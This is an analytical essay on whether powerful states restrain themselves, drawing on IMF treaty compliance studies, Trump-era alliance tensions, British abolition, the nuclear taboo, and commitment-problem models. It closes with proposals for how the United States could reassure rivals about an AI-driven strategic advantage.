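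In *International Law and State Behavior*, Simmons (2000) tested whether a legal promise by itself affects how governments behave. She studied Article VIII of the IMF's founding treaty. Governments that accept it promise, among other things, not to restrict currency payments for ordinary international transactions. The IMF does not directly reward governments for accepting or punish them for staying out, and a government cannot formally withdraw its acceptance. Simmons argued that governments accept Article VIII to reassure investors and keep the promise to protect their reputations. If she is right, Article VIII restrains governments without coercion or goodwill.

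Her data cover up to 133 countries between 1967 and 1997. Signatories restricted payments in 26 per cent of their yearly observations, compared with 76 per cent for other countries. The two groups also differed in other ways, such as economic growth and currency reserves. After adjusting for such differences, she estimated that signing reduced the chance of restrictions by up to 27 percentage points.

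In reply, von Stein's *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) compared this method to testing a drug by letting people choose whether to take it, since those who took it might have been different to begin with. The share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent in roughly the four years before they signed. The IMF encouraged this pattern by generally urging governments to sign only after they had removed most of their restrictions.

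Some reasons for signing, such as a government's commitment to liberal economic policy, are hard to measure, so von Stein modelled the decisions to sign and to restrict payments together, allowing unmeasured traits to affect both. She found that governments with unmeasured reasons to sign were also less likely to impose restrictions. Once she accounted for this, signing made restrictions 13 percentage points less likely in the first year after a government had lifted them, and had almost no effect later. She concluded that Article VIII mostly screens out governments that are unlikely to comply.

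Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, answered that a treaty can screen governments and still constrain those that join. A government may sign sincerely, then face an unexpected crisis and hesitate to break its word because it has staked its reputation. They also found that the rival model included a variable that could equal 1 only for countries that had already signed, so the variable predicted signing almost perfectly and the model could not produce reliable estimates. When they reran the model without correcting for hidden traits, the estimated effect in the first year rose only from about 10 to 14 points. Most of the gap between the two sides came from other choices, such as how to allow for the time since a country's last restriction.

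They then compared countries that signed with countries that did not, matching them on past restrictions and other characteristics. They could follow 66 countries from four years before signing to one year after, and found good matches for 42 to 47 of them.

| Study | Comparison | Estimated fall in the chance of restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Simmons | Signatories and others, adjusted for measured differences | Up to 27 points |
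| von Stein | The same data, also allowing for unmeasured reasons to sign | 13 points in the first year after restrictions end, then almost none |
| Simmons and Hopkins | Signatories matched with similar non-signatories | 18 points in the year of signing, 24 in the next |

The matched estimates are imprecise. The 95 per cent interval for the first just includes zero, and the interval for the second runs from about 4 to 43 points. Matching also cannot remove unmeasured differences, which were the original objection. Simmons and Hopkins tried to measure a government's political will by its openness to foreign capital, its membership of the world trade system and its level of democracy, but these are rough proxies. The evidence favours some constraining effect in the first years, on governments already inclined to comply.

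What restrained these governments may not restrain a dominant one, because many of them needed foreign investors more than investors needed them. The post-war currency system rested on the United States' promise to exchange foreign governments' dollars for gold. In 1971 it stopped doing so without the other members' agreement, and they kept using the dollar because they had no good substitute.

### The United States and its allies in 2025 and 2026

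Donald Trump's return to the presidency in January 2025 was a harder test, because he was openly hostile to many of the institutions that earlier American governments built. The competing accounts lead to different expectations about such a government.

| Account | After the Soviet collapse | Under an American government hostile to the institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Ikenberry's theory in 2000 | Institutions last and grow deeper | The cost of breaking with partners keeps it mostly within the rules |
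| Balance-of-power realism | Institutions weaken and allies become rivals | It uses its advantage, and allies arm themselves or look for other partners |
| Selection of the willing | Institutions last while members want what they require | It complies less, because the wish that led the country to join has gone |

On his first day back in office, Trump ordered the United States to leave the World Health Organization. Q107's *Read the full transcript of Carney's speech to World Economic Forum* recounts that by January 2026 he was threatening allies with tariffs and pressing to acquire Greenland from Denmark, a fellow NATO member. Ikenberry wrote in 2000 that the advanced democracies were so closely tied that serious cheating either could not happen or would not matter. That claim is hard to reconcile with a demand for an ally's territory backed by economic threats.

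Realists were right that a strong state might turn on its partners, but those who expected the alliance to decay soon after the Cold War were wrong by decades. The change followed an election rather than a sudden shift in power, which fits the selection account better. The change also exposes a weakness in Ikenberry's argument about democracy. Open debate and regular elections let allies see what a government is planning, but elections also let voters replace it with one that rejects its predecessors' promises.

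In a speech to the World Economic Forum at Davos on 20 January 2026, Canada's prime minister quoted Thucydides' line that the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must (Carney 2026, *Davos 2026*). He objected to treating it as the natural logic of international relations. He said countries were tempted to accommodate the strong in the hope that compliance would keep them safe, but that it would not. The line comes from Thucydides' account of Athens' ultimatum to Melos, which is an awkward example for Carney because compliance would have saved the islanders. His warning makes more sense where a strong state can keep raising its demands.

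Carney also admitted that the old order had been partly a fiction. Countries like Canada had known that the strongest would exempt themselves from the rules when it suited them, and had mostly kept quiet because American dominance helped provide open sea lanes, a stable financial system and collective security. This supports a more modest version of Ikenberry's theory, in which an order can serve weaker states well for decades, and keep their consent, even if it binds the leading state only loosely.

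Carney argued that a dominant state cannot keep profiting from its relationships if it abandons the rules, because its allies will reduce their dependence on it. Canada was doubling its defence spending by the end of the decade, had signed twelve trade and security deals on four continents in six months, and had just agreed new partnerships with China and Qatar. Realists would expect a threatened ally to seek protection this way, and Ikenberry thinks a dominant state should fear this loss of cooperation. But Carney was defending his own government's policy, and announcing new partners is easier than replacing a neighbour that buys most of Canada's exports. Berry and Shelton (2026) reported in *Canada's Carney says world order 'in the midst of a rupture'* that the speech won a standing ovation but did not impress Trump.

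Carney thought middle powers would have to act together. When each negotiates alone with a dominant state, he said, they compete to be the most accommodating. Bruges exploited the same weakness among German merchants until their towns could make them all observe a boycott. The middle powers cannot force one another to comply in this way. Carney proposed different coalitions for different issues, including buyers' clubs for critical minerals, but a member can still accept a better offer from Washington.

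This pressure is weaker still because allies need years to build new trade routes and armies, so much of the harm from mistreating them falls on later American governments. In the example of the victor, institutions leave the country better off only after twenty years, but a president serves for four or eight. A leader who cares mainly about his own term may break a bargain that is still good for his country, much as a king at war defaulted on loans that his successors would have liked to renew.

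The day after Carney's speech, Trump said he would not take Greenland by force. He also dropped the tariffs he had announced against Denmark and seven other European countries over the island, citing a framework for a deal he had worked out with NATO's secretary general. European governments had been discussing tariffs of their own, and American share prices had fallen sharply the day before. If the prospect of European tariffs moved him, the allies had some success without coercion in the narrow sense. But the fall in share prices or the offer of a deal could also explain his retreat, and he remained free to repeat the threat.

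## Moral motives and norms against using an advantage

The fear of losing trade or allies restrains a strong government only while the loss would hurt it. A government that thought it wrong to use its advantage would hold back even with nothing to lose, so moral conviction might protect weak parties that have no trade or support to withhold. Realists reply that governments abandon such convictions when acting on them would seriously harm their interests. The counterexamples people cite most often are Britain's campaign against the slave trade and the absence of nuclear attacks since 1945.

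### Conscience, disapproval and habit

A president may refuse to bomb a city because he could not live with having done it. This kind of conscience is a form of goodwill, and the restraint it provides ends when he leaves office.

A president with no moral objection to using an advantage may still expect allies to close their bases to him and voters to desert him if he does. He is responding to a norm, a standard of conduct that people expect of one another and enforce by disapproval. Those who disapprove may act from moral conviction, but he need not share it. A norm of this kind can be a binding limit because he would lose their cooperation by violating it. Its strength depends on how much they can withhold from him.

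A president may also never consider bombing the city, because nobody around him would suggest it. This kind of habit is close to what Hurd calls legitimacy, and it can outlast many leaders. But it is a voluntary limit, since any leader can end it by asking for a plan to bomb the city.

### Britain and the slave trade

In the years before Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807, British ships carried about half of the enslaved Africans who crossed the Atlantic, and British colonies grew 55 per cent of the world's sugar. In 1833 Parliament voted to free the slaves in its colonies. Britain also kept pressing other countries to end their slave trade, and Cuba, the last big importer, gave way in 1867. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) calls this campaign the most expensive international moral effort in modern history and estimates that it cost Britain 1.78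 per cent of national income a year for sixty years. Norway, the most generous aid donor of the late twentieth century, gave about 1 per cent.

| Cost to Britain, 1808–67 | Share of national income a year |
|---|---|
| Naval, legal and diplomatic suppression | 0.05% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Lost slave trade, including supplies to traders | 0.55% |
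| Lost exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Lost exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Lost business carrying sugar | 0.23% |
| Dearer sugar for British consumers | 0.24% |
| Total as published | 1.78% |

The lines add up to 1.95 per cent. The difference between this sum and the published total equals the loss of exports to West Africa, so the published total may leave that item out.

British campaigners for a naval memorial have quoted the total as if the navy had spent it all. The historian Alan Lester objects that only the smallest item in it paid for suppression, and that most of the rest is money Britain might have earned from slavery. He is right about the navy's spending, but the forgone earnings matter most as a measure of restraint. They are also the least certain part of the total, because they depend on how British trade would have grown if slavery had continued.

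The campaign also killed about 5,000 Britons, mostly through disease, and damaged relations with France and the United States. Kaufmann and Pape looked for a hidden profit and found none. The naval bases in West Africa lay far from the main sea routes, and Britain's share of world sugar production fell to 15 per cent by 1850 as competitors went on importing slaves.

Moral disapproval alone does not explain the policy. Most Britons already thought slavery immoral in the mid-eighteenth century, but hardly anybody campaigned against it until the 1780s. Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview about abolition, describes many people who learned about the slave trade, thought it evil and did nothing.

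Kaufmann and Pape trace the change to Protestant Dissenters, members of churches outside the Church of England. Dissenters saw slavery as part of a wider corruption that included the aristocracy and the established Church, which also denied them many rights. Many expected God to punish England for it. They were therefore willing to make large sacrifices, though they cared as much about redeeming their own country as about Africans, whose cultures they knew little about and did not respect.

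The Dissenters never came close to a majority. Before 1807 their cause had about thirty committed supporters in the House of Commons, nicknamed the Saints. But politicians in both main parties wanted to look responsive to the public, and abolition threatened them less than reforming Parliament would have. After the Reform Act of 1832, Dissenters made up about a fifth of the electorate, a larger share than the gap between the two main parties in any election from 1835 to 1857. A government that offended them could therefore lose office. One fell in 1841 when thirty-three of its own members deserted it over a plan to let in cheap sugar grown by slaves.

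Kaufmann and Pape call this kind of alliance a "saintly logroll". In an ordinary logroll, politicians trade votes on one issue for votes on another. The Saints would not compromise on slavery and agreed on little else, so a party that wanted the credit for abolition had to accept their programme and got no other votes in return.

Lester goes too far in concluding from this that British policy was mostly self-interested. The politicians may have been calculating, but the voters they feared were accepting real losses for a moral cause. More recent research gives conviction a larger role among the politicians too. Gwee and Tan studied parliamentary votes on whether to end the naval patrols and found that ideology best explained support for the patrols, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025).

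So moral conviction restrained a great power at considerable cost, but this depended on a group of voters who could punish politicians for ignoring it. Enslaved people could not vote, but their revolts affected British opinion, especially after planters responded to an 1831 rising in Jamaica by killing hundreds of people and burning churches.

People with moral objections to the slave trade also lost when enough others had different priorities. In 1846 Parliament ended the extra duties on foreign sugar, and demand for slaves in Cuba and Brazil rose sharply. The navy also reduced its squadron off West Africa when it needed ships for the Opium War and the Crimean War, according to Lester, who cites the historian David Eltis.

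Britain enforced its moral opposition to the slave trade mainly on countries that couldn't resist. It searched Portuguese and Brazilian ships without consent and in 1850 sent warships into Brazilian harbours, but it backed down when the United States objected to similar searches. Blackburn writes in *Gunboat Abolitionism* that Britain bullied Spain and Brazil into search treaties, and that the Africans it handed over to those countries' authorities were often little better off than slaves. A weak state could hardly assume that a powerful state with strong moral convictions would leave it alone.

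### The American monopoly, 1945–1949

From July 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs. It dropped two on Japan and then used no more, although it soon came to regard the Soviet Union as an enemy. In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States offered to place atomic energy under international control, but the Soviet Union rejected the terms. When Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin in 1948, American and British aircraft flew in supplies.

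President Truman seems to have had scruples about the atomic bomb. The day after the attack on Nagasaki, he ordered that no more be dropped without his permission and told his cabinet that killing another 100,000 people was too horrible to think about. In 1948 he refused to give the armed forces custody of the bombs, which he said killed women and children and were not ordinary weapons. He nevertheless defended the attacks on Japan for the rest of his life.

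He also had practical reasons to hold back. The United States had about a dozen bombs in 1947 and about fifty in 1948, and technicians needed days to assemble one. Military planners doubted that so few bombs would defeat a country as large as the Soviet Union. The Soviet army might also have overrun western Europe in response, and that threat was coercion even without nuclear weapons. American restraint during the nuclear monopoly is weak evidence of goodwill, because the United States may not have gained from using its advantage.

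### A taboo or a calculation?

States built about 125,000 nuclear warheads in the seventy years after 1945, and none has exploded in war since Nagasaki. Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, calls the usual explanation, deterrence through fear of retaliation, "either wrong or incomplete". Fear of retaliation mattered only once other countries had the bomb, and it does not easily explain why nuclear states didn't use theirs against enemies that had none. She argues that a taboo developed, which she described to SGI Quarterly as a normative prohibition on using the weapons.

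Other scholars can explain the same record without morality. As Tannenwald acknowledges, realists would say that any tradition of non-use serves the interests of the strongest nuclear states. Rationalists would say that a convention against using such destructive weapons is obviously sensible when nobody can defend against them. All these accounts predict that states will usually not use nuclear weapons, so only the details of particular decisions can distinguish between them.

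| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Too few bombs | Leaders become readier to use them as the stockpile grows |
| Little military value | Leaders drop the idea when advisers find no good target, and return to it when they find one |
| Fear of precedent | Leaders worry that other states will later use the weapons against them or their allies |
| Deterrence | Leaders spare enemies that can retaliate or have a nuclear protector, but not others |
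| Taboo | Leaders reject strikes that they expect to work, or never ask about them, and those who favour use complain of the stigma |

The Korean War is the best-documented test of the norm against using nuclear weapons. In November 1950 Truman told reporters that using the atomic bomb was under active consideration, and Britain's prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington in alarm. *Nuclear Shibboleths* (2024) recounts that the Eisenhower administration then seriously considered using atomic weapons to end the war. By 1953 the United States had more than a thousand warheads, so a shortage of weapons no longer explains its restraint. In March of that year Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that they would somehow have to destroy the taboo surrounding the weapons.

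This is good evidence for a norm, because it comes from men who did not share the norm and saw it as an obstacle. The same evidence also shows that nuclear use was not yet unthinkable. In the Berlin crisis of 1961, advisers gave President Kennedy a four-stage plan of escalation ending in general nuclear war. Pauly's *Containing the Atom* (2010) describes a tradition of non-use that raises the threshold for nuclear use without entirely binding later leaders, and the record supports that more modest description.

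Deterrence is hard to rule out as a reason the United States did not use nuclear weapons in Korea and Vietnam, where the enemy had Soviet and Chinese backing. It is a weaker explanation for American restraint in the Gulf War of 1991, since Iraq had no nuclear weapons or nuclear protector. Colin Powell, then the top American general, recalled in his memoirs that he had asked for a study of nuclear options. It found that seriously damaging one Iraqi armoured division would take a considerable number of small nuclear weapons, and he had the study destroyed. The finding supports the argument that nuclear weapons went unused because they had little military value. Powell's decision to destroy the study suggests that he also expected it to shock people.

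Fear of precedent is especially hard to separate from a taboo, because a leader worries about breaking a tradition only if he thinks there is one. But the two would protect a weak country differently. A leader who fears only that others will copy him might use the bomb if he thought his rivals would never be able to.

### What Americans say they would accept

If voters would punish a president for using nuclear weapons, he would have a reason to hold back whatever his own morals. Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013), in *Atomic Aversion*, tested whether Americans object to nuclear use as such or only when it brings no advantage. Respondents read an invented news story in which al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon in Syria, and chose between a nuclear and a conventional strike on the site. The nuclear strike always had a 90 per cent chance of success. Each respondent was randomly given a version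 of the story in which the conventional strike had a 90, 70 or 45 per cent chance.

When the nuclear and conventional strikes were equally likely to succeed, about a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear one. That share rose to about two-fifths when the conventional strike had a 70 per cent chance of success, and to about half when it had a 45 per cent chance. Most people who opposed nuclear use said they feared setting a precedent that could lead other states to attack the United States or its allies with nuclear weapons. These results are evidence against a strict taboo, which should not weaken as the benefits of using nuclear weapons grow. They are still consistent with a milder aversion, since most respondents chose the conventional strike when it was equally likely to succeed.

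Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, asked respondents to imagine a war in which Iran attacks the United States and the United States invades. The United States expects to win, but 20,000 more American soldiers will die if the fighting goes on. The president could instead drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to force a surrender. About 56 per cent of respondents preferred the bomb when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and about 48 per cent when it would kill 2 million. About two-thirds preferred a conventional air raid that would kill 100,000, so some people objected specifically to the nuclear weapon.

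Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, repeated this scenario with 2,957 Americans in autumn 2024 and varied the number of soldiers at risk. The share who preferred a strike that would kill 100,000 Iranians rose from about 14 per cent when the story gave no figure for American deaths to 50 per cent when 40,000 soldiers were at risk. For a strike that would kill 2 million, the share rose from about 15 to 36 per cent. More than a fifth of respondents chose a nuclear strike to save 100 soldiers. In the version with 2 million deaths, that meant killing 20,000 civilians for each soldier saved.

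When Slovic and colleagues first asked people about only the larger strike and then offered them the smaller one as well, support for a strike increased. They argue that 100,000 deaths looked better next to 2 million. If leaders react the same way, the officials who draw up their options can make a massacre look moderate.

In the versions of the 2024 survey where the bomb would save every soldier at risk, at most half of respondents supported using it, so these results don't show that Americans are eager for nuclear war. Support was lower than in 2017, but that isn't evidence that attitudes have changed, because the respondents were paid volunteers on an online platform and may differ from the wider public.

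### Whether leaders are more reluctant

Political leaders, not the public, order nuclear strikes. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Where Is the Nuclear Taboo* (2011) argued that the public and the political elite must be divided, because virtually nobody in Washington had talked seriously about using nuclear weapons in a preventive war against Iran. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) objected that the survey scenarios lack real political stakes and context. For example, respondents who choose a nuclear strike don't have to deal with allies afterward.

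Pauly's *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018) offers some direct evidence about elites. In declassified records of Cold War war games, Pauly found that the American officials and experts who played were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against enemies that had none. But the players knew that no real soldiers would die if they held back, and saving soldiers moved the public most in the surveys. Slovic and colleagues warn that leaders may share the same distortions as everyone else. An American president can also order a nuclear strike without anyone's consent, so officials' reluctance protects a weak country only if they can persuade the president or are willing to disobey.

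The surveys are more damaging to the idea that voters enforce the norm. A president who expected half the country to support him would have little to fear at home, though he might still fear disapproval abroad. According to a 1950 American policy paper quoted in Schwartz (2024), the American people would probably rally behind a nuclear war against the Soviet Union, but many would doubt that it was just, and proportionately more people would doubt it in other countries, particularly in western Europe. If so, much of the norm's force depends on how much the United States needs its allies.

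### What a weak party could infer

A long record of restraint is reassuring only if the strong party often had something to gain by ending it. Suppose a weak country thinks a nuclear power is equally likely to be principled, and never use the bomb, or calculating, and use it in any year when it expects to gain. If such a year comes once in twenty years on average, a calculating power has less than a 2 per cent chance of going eighty years without using the bomb, so after eighty years of restraint the weak country should be about 98 per cent confident that the power is principled. If such a year comes only once in a hundred years, a calculating power has a 45 per cent chance of the same record, and the weak country should be only about 69 per cent confident.

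Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, and the doubts about military value suggest that real temptations have been rare. The calculation also depends on the strong country's character staying the same. The United States has shown restraint for eighty years under more than a dozen presidents, which is stronger evidence of the country's character than one president's scruples would be, but the next president may still be different.

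A weak party can therefore treat past moral restraint as a reason to expect less danger, but it would be unwise to give up other protection. It would do better to ask who would object if the strong party attacked, and whether the strong party needs those people. British abolitionists built this kind of opposition over decades, through pamphlets, petitions and pledges from candidates.

Onlookers do not sympathize with everyone, however. In the survey by Slovic and colleagues, people who agreed that "some people deserve to suffer" were more willing to use nuclear weapons on Iranian civilians. A norm that protects others may do little for the people of a weak country whose government has made enemies.

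## Promises about power not yet held

A state's record of restraint shows how it used the power it had, but is much weaker evidence of how it would act with far more power, when rivals could no longer hurt it or withhold anything it wanted. A promise about how to use such power is especially hard to believe because the state would have to keep it after the other side had lost the means to respond to a breach.

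### Fighting to avoid a worse peace

War destroys lives and property, so there is nearly always some division of whatever is in dispute that both sides would prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why rational governments sometimes fail to agree on one. Part of his answer is the same commitment problem that made merchants refuse to lend to kings. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that several versions of this problem have a common cause, a large and rapid shift in power.

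Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 each period, and each values a payoff next period at 0.9 times the same payoff now. They are evenly matched today, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of the prize, so each can expect 0.4 a period from fighting now. By the next period, one state will be strong enough to take the whole prize at no cost, and the other will be too weak to secure any of it.

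1. War now would leave the declining state 0.4 a period for ever, which is worth 0.4/(1 − 0.9) = 4.
2. Peace would give it at most the whole prize this period, worth 1, and nothing afterwards.
3. It therefore fights, although the whole stream of prizes is worth 10 and the war leaves only 8 for the two states together.
4. If the rising state could commit to leave it a share x of every later prize, peace would be worth up to 1 + 9x. This reaches 4 when x is one third.

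The rising state would gladly make that promise, because giving up this period's prize and then keeping two-thirds of every later one is worth 6, compared with 4 from war. But once it was strong, it would gain by taking the remaining third as well, and both states know this from the start.

Neither state in the example is mistaken about the other's motives, and neither wants a war. Fearon stresses that the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will later have to accept, not because it expects an invasion. Repeated dealings do not solve the problem, because a threat of future hostility does not deter a state that the hostility will not hurt. Fearon makes a similar point about two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and the victim could not retaliate.

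Powell's general condition is that war follows when the shift in power within one period is larger than what the war would destroy. In the example, what the rising state can secure by force grows from 4 today to 10 next period, which is worth 9 today. That gain of 5 exceeds the 2 that war would destroy. A slower shift could pass peacefully. If the decline were fairly steady over five periods, the rising state could give the declining state the whole prize in each period, which would be worth about 4.1 to the declining state, slightly more than war.

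The declining state gets an offer only because it can still fight. If war would bring it less than 0.1 per period, it would accept even the worst peace, and the rising state would not need to reassure it. The rising state is therefore being coerced, and the coercion ends when the shift in power is complete. Ikenberry's victorious states bound themselves because they expected their lead to shrink, a reason that does not apply to a state whose lead is still growing.

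Fearon uses the example of German leaders before 1914, who feared the growth of Russian military power. A stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans and endangered Germany's ally Austria-Hungary without attacking either country. Russia might have liked to promise moderation, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon thinks this problem made German leaders more willing to risk war, but he does not claim that it caused the war by itself, because they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

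A rising state can sometimes solve the problem by giving away part of its new strength. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. A power that gained territory let its rivals gain some too, which reduced their reason to attack it. This works because the rivals receive the means to protect themselves and don't have to rely on a promise.

### Could AI give one state a decisive advantage?

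Some writers expect advanced AI to cause a larger and faster shift in power than the one Germany feared in 1914. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could reassure its rivals if it seemed about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for it to impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. They have in mind AI systems that outperform people at most or all mental work and might design new weapons or carry out devastating cyberattacks. A small lead in building such systems might grow into a large one, because AI can help develop its successors.

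A rival that expected this might attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory and concludes that the risk is significant. Other writers whom Patell and Guest cite think such a war unlikely.

The advantage itself may be impossible to gain. A state that wanted to dominate a nuclear power would have to reduce the expected damage from retaliation to a level it could accept, and a handful of surviving warheads could destroy several cities. Patell and Guest cite researchers at RAND, among others, for the view that this would require demanding technical conditions. They also cite a forthcoming paper by Coates, who concludes that even sole possession of powerful AI would probably not be enough. By contrast, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, observe that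 extra nuclear weapons add little once a state is sure it can retaliate, whereas AI's strategic value has no obvious limit.

These doubts should comfort nuclear powers more than other countries. A state without nuclear weapons could lose its independence to a country whose lead fell well short of decisive. Preventive war also remains a danger, since a government may attack over an advantage that its rival would never have gained.

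Patell and Guest use "restraint" to mean a decision not to threaten a rival's survival, which is narrower than forgoing every gain that power allows. The declining state in the example needed a third of the prize, so a promise of survival alone would not have stopped it from fighting. A rival that feared a harsh peace more than destruction would also want assurances about its territory and trade.

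### What would a believable signal cost?

Patell and Guest identify two reasons why ordinary reassurances fail when made before a large gain in power. The power shift problem is that a loss that would hurt the United States today might be trivial once AI had made it far richer and stronger. The type shift problem is that the country's intentions may change before it has to keep its promise, because voters elect someone else or because the same leaders become more ambitious once domination is possible.

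In their model of the type shift problem, a rival attacks if it thinks the chance of domination is greater than its loss from war divided by its loss from being dominated. Suppose it would lose 20 from war and 100 from domination, so it would tolerate up to a 20 per cent chance of domination. If each American election had a 10 per cent chance of producing a government that would use the advantage, the chance of getting at least one such government would be 19 per cent after two elections and 27 per cent after three. A promise from a president whom everyone trusted would therefore prevent an attack for about eight years.

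A government can try to make its promise more believable by accepting a cost. Patell and Guest distinguish four kinds of costly signal by when the government bears the cost and whether its later conduct affects that cost. The standard examples of two kinds, sunk costs and instalment costs, come from governments that wanted to show they would fight.

| Signal | When the government pays | Example | Difficulty in promising restraint |
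|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge that stakes its reputation | The loss has to match the gain from domination |
| Sunk cost | At once, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops | An aggressive government would pay it too |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Running a military base abroad | An aggressive government would pay it too |
| Reducible cost | At once, but it recovers the money by keeping the promise | A deposit with a third party | The deposit has to match the gain from domination |

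A few more invented figures show why sunk costs fail. Suppose war would also cost the United States 20, and domination would be worth nothing to a restrained government but 100 to an aggressive one. The restrained government would pay up to 20 to avoid the war. The aggressive one would pay up to 120, because avoiding the war would also give it the chance to dominate. The rival therefore could not tell from any payment which government it faced.

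Tying hands can work even if the rival does not know anybody's motives. If the penalty for breaking the promise were at least 100, even an aggressive government would keep it. The promise would then be a binding limit, provided that the United States could not cancel the penalty.

Reputation is unlikely to supply such a penalty. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the country gained from it. Foreign governments could punish the United States by refusing to deal with it, but only if it still needed them. Patell and Guest think some penalty would remain, since Americans might prefer leading a prosperous world to ruling a hostile one, but they think it would probably be too small to deter a president from breaking the promise.

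They also list measures the United States could take soon, such as appointing officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty, instructing AI systems to respect it, and giving Congress more control over the use of force. The wording of such laws would matter a great deal. A bill introduced in 2014 would have required consultation with Congress before a significant armed conflict, which it defined as a combat operation involving members of the armed forces and lasting more than a week. An attack with AI-designed weapons might involve no soldiers and be over in a day. New rules could also alarm rivals by suggesting that the United States expected to have such weapons.

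Each of these measures is weak, and Patell and Guest hope several together might be enough. But an American government could reverse most of them on its own, which makes them voluntary limits. They would slow a government that wanted to dominate others, and this would give its opponents at home time to object.

### Removing the option

A government that cannot promise to resist the temptation to dominate its rivals might be able to make domination very difficult or impossible. Patell and Guest call such an action a foreclosure guarantee. For example, the United States might build AI systems that lack the dangerous abilities or that refuse to use them even when their operators ask.

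Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse reliably. A rival would also have to check the systems it knew about and be convinced that no secret ones existed, which could mean tracking large amounts of computing power across the United States. As with the arms treaties discussed earlier, such inspections might reveal secrets the inspected state wants to protect.

Even perfect inspection of AI systems might not be enough. An AI system that helped with ordinary science could produce inventions that armed forces later turn into weapons without any further use of AI. It might also help build a successor without the same limits. Developers could try to make each generation pass its limits on to the next, but that would make mistakes in the limits hard to correct, and somebody could use the same technique to entrench bad rules.

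Patell and Guest then consider three mechanisms that they call speculative. One is escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the United States keeps its word. For example, the United States might keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them after a breach. If the United States got its deposit back on a fixed date, an aggressive government could wait until then to break its word. Indefinite storage would solve that problem, but the United States might be able to retake the chips by force, or might become so rich that losing them would matter little.

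Active shields are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. They would have to make up most of the American arsenal, and rivals would have to be sure that nobody could remove the restriction. The United States might also fake an attack on itself to unlock its weapons, while a rival might try to hide a real attack to keep them locked. Disabling any missile that entered a particular country's airspace would be simpler, because the missile would only have to determine its location.

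If the United States struck first, automatic degradation would destroy or lock important American assets, for example by cutting the power to military data centres. The nearest precedent is the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Any participant could notify the UN Security Council of a serious breach, and UN sanctions would then return unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. A similar device for AI would have to produce almost no false alarms. An override would make false alarms less dangerous, but a dominant state might use it to escape the penalty.

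Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept anything like this today, and they are not sure it should. Their three mechanisms show how much a state might have to give up before a well-informed and frightened rival would believe its promises.

### Why uncertainty helps

However, rivals are unlikely to be well informed. They may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will gain it first, or that it would use the advantage to destroy them. They may also expect to catch up within a few years, in which case the promise would only have to hold until then. Patell and Guest conclude that these conditions make reassurance much easier, because it only has to reduce a rival's fear enough to prevent an attack.

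Suppose again that a rival will attack if it sees more than a 20 per cent chance of domination. It thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the advantage is possible and, if so, a 60 per cent chance that the United States will be first. The rival therefore sees a 30 per cent chance that the United States will gain the advantage. To avoid an attack, the United States needs only to persuade the rival that, if it gained the advantage, the chance it would use it is no more than two-thirds. If the rival were certain that the United States would gain the advantage, it would have to believe that this chance was no more than 20 per cent.

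The conclusion is sound, but uncertainty may not help for long. If AI systems kept improving and the United States pulled ahead, the rival would become surer that the advantage was possible and that the United States would hold it. Reassurances that had once been strong enough would no longer be, and stronger ones would by then be harder to give. Powell describes something similar in the 1930s. British leaders were unsure how much Hitler wanted and made concessions in the hope of satisfying him. After he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, they became increasingly confident that he wanted more than they were willing to give, and war came as their uncertainty shrank.

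Rivals might therefore do better to seek binding limits early, while nobody knows who will lead. A government that thinks it may end up behind will want limits on whoever is ahead out of self-interest, but it loses that motive once it knows it will win.

### The Baruch Plan, 1946

The United States already had a monopoly on atomic weapons when it proposed limits on them. On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, its representative on the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, offered to give up the bomb in return for international control of atomic energy. In his speech, which Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces, he proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would manage or own all dangerous atomic activities and inspect and license the rest. Only the Authority would be allowed to do research on atomic explosives. No country could use its Security Council veto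 to protect itself from punishment for a breach.

The plan would have come into effect in stages, which the Authority's charter was to set out.

| Stage | What every country would give up | What the United States would give up in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | Nothing yet | Enough information to explain its proposals |
| Ratification | The veto over punishment for atomic violations | Further information that the Authority needed |
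| Building up the controls | Uranium and thorium, then dangerous plants | Nothing more until the controls worked |
| Controls in full operation | Nothing more | Bomb production, existing bombs and the remaining know-how |

According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), the United States would have guaranteed to eliminate its stockpile, but only once the Authority could ensure that no other state was able to build a bomb. An earlier American report, on which Baruch drew, had left open how long the country would go on making bombs. It said that production need not stop even when the plan came into force (quoted by the Nuclear Museum).

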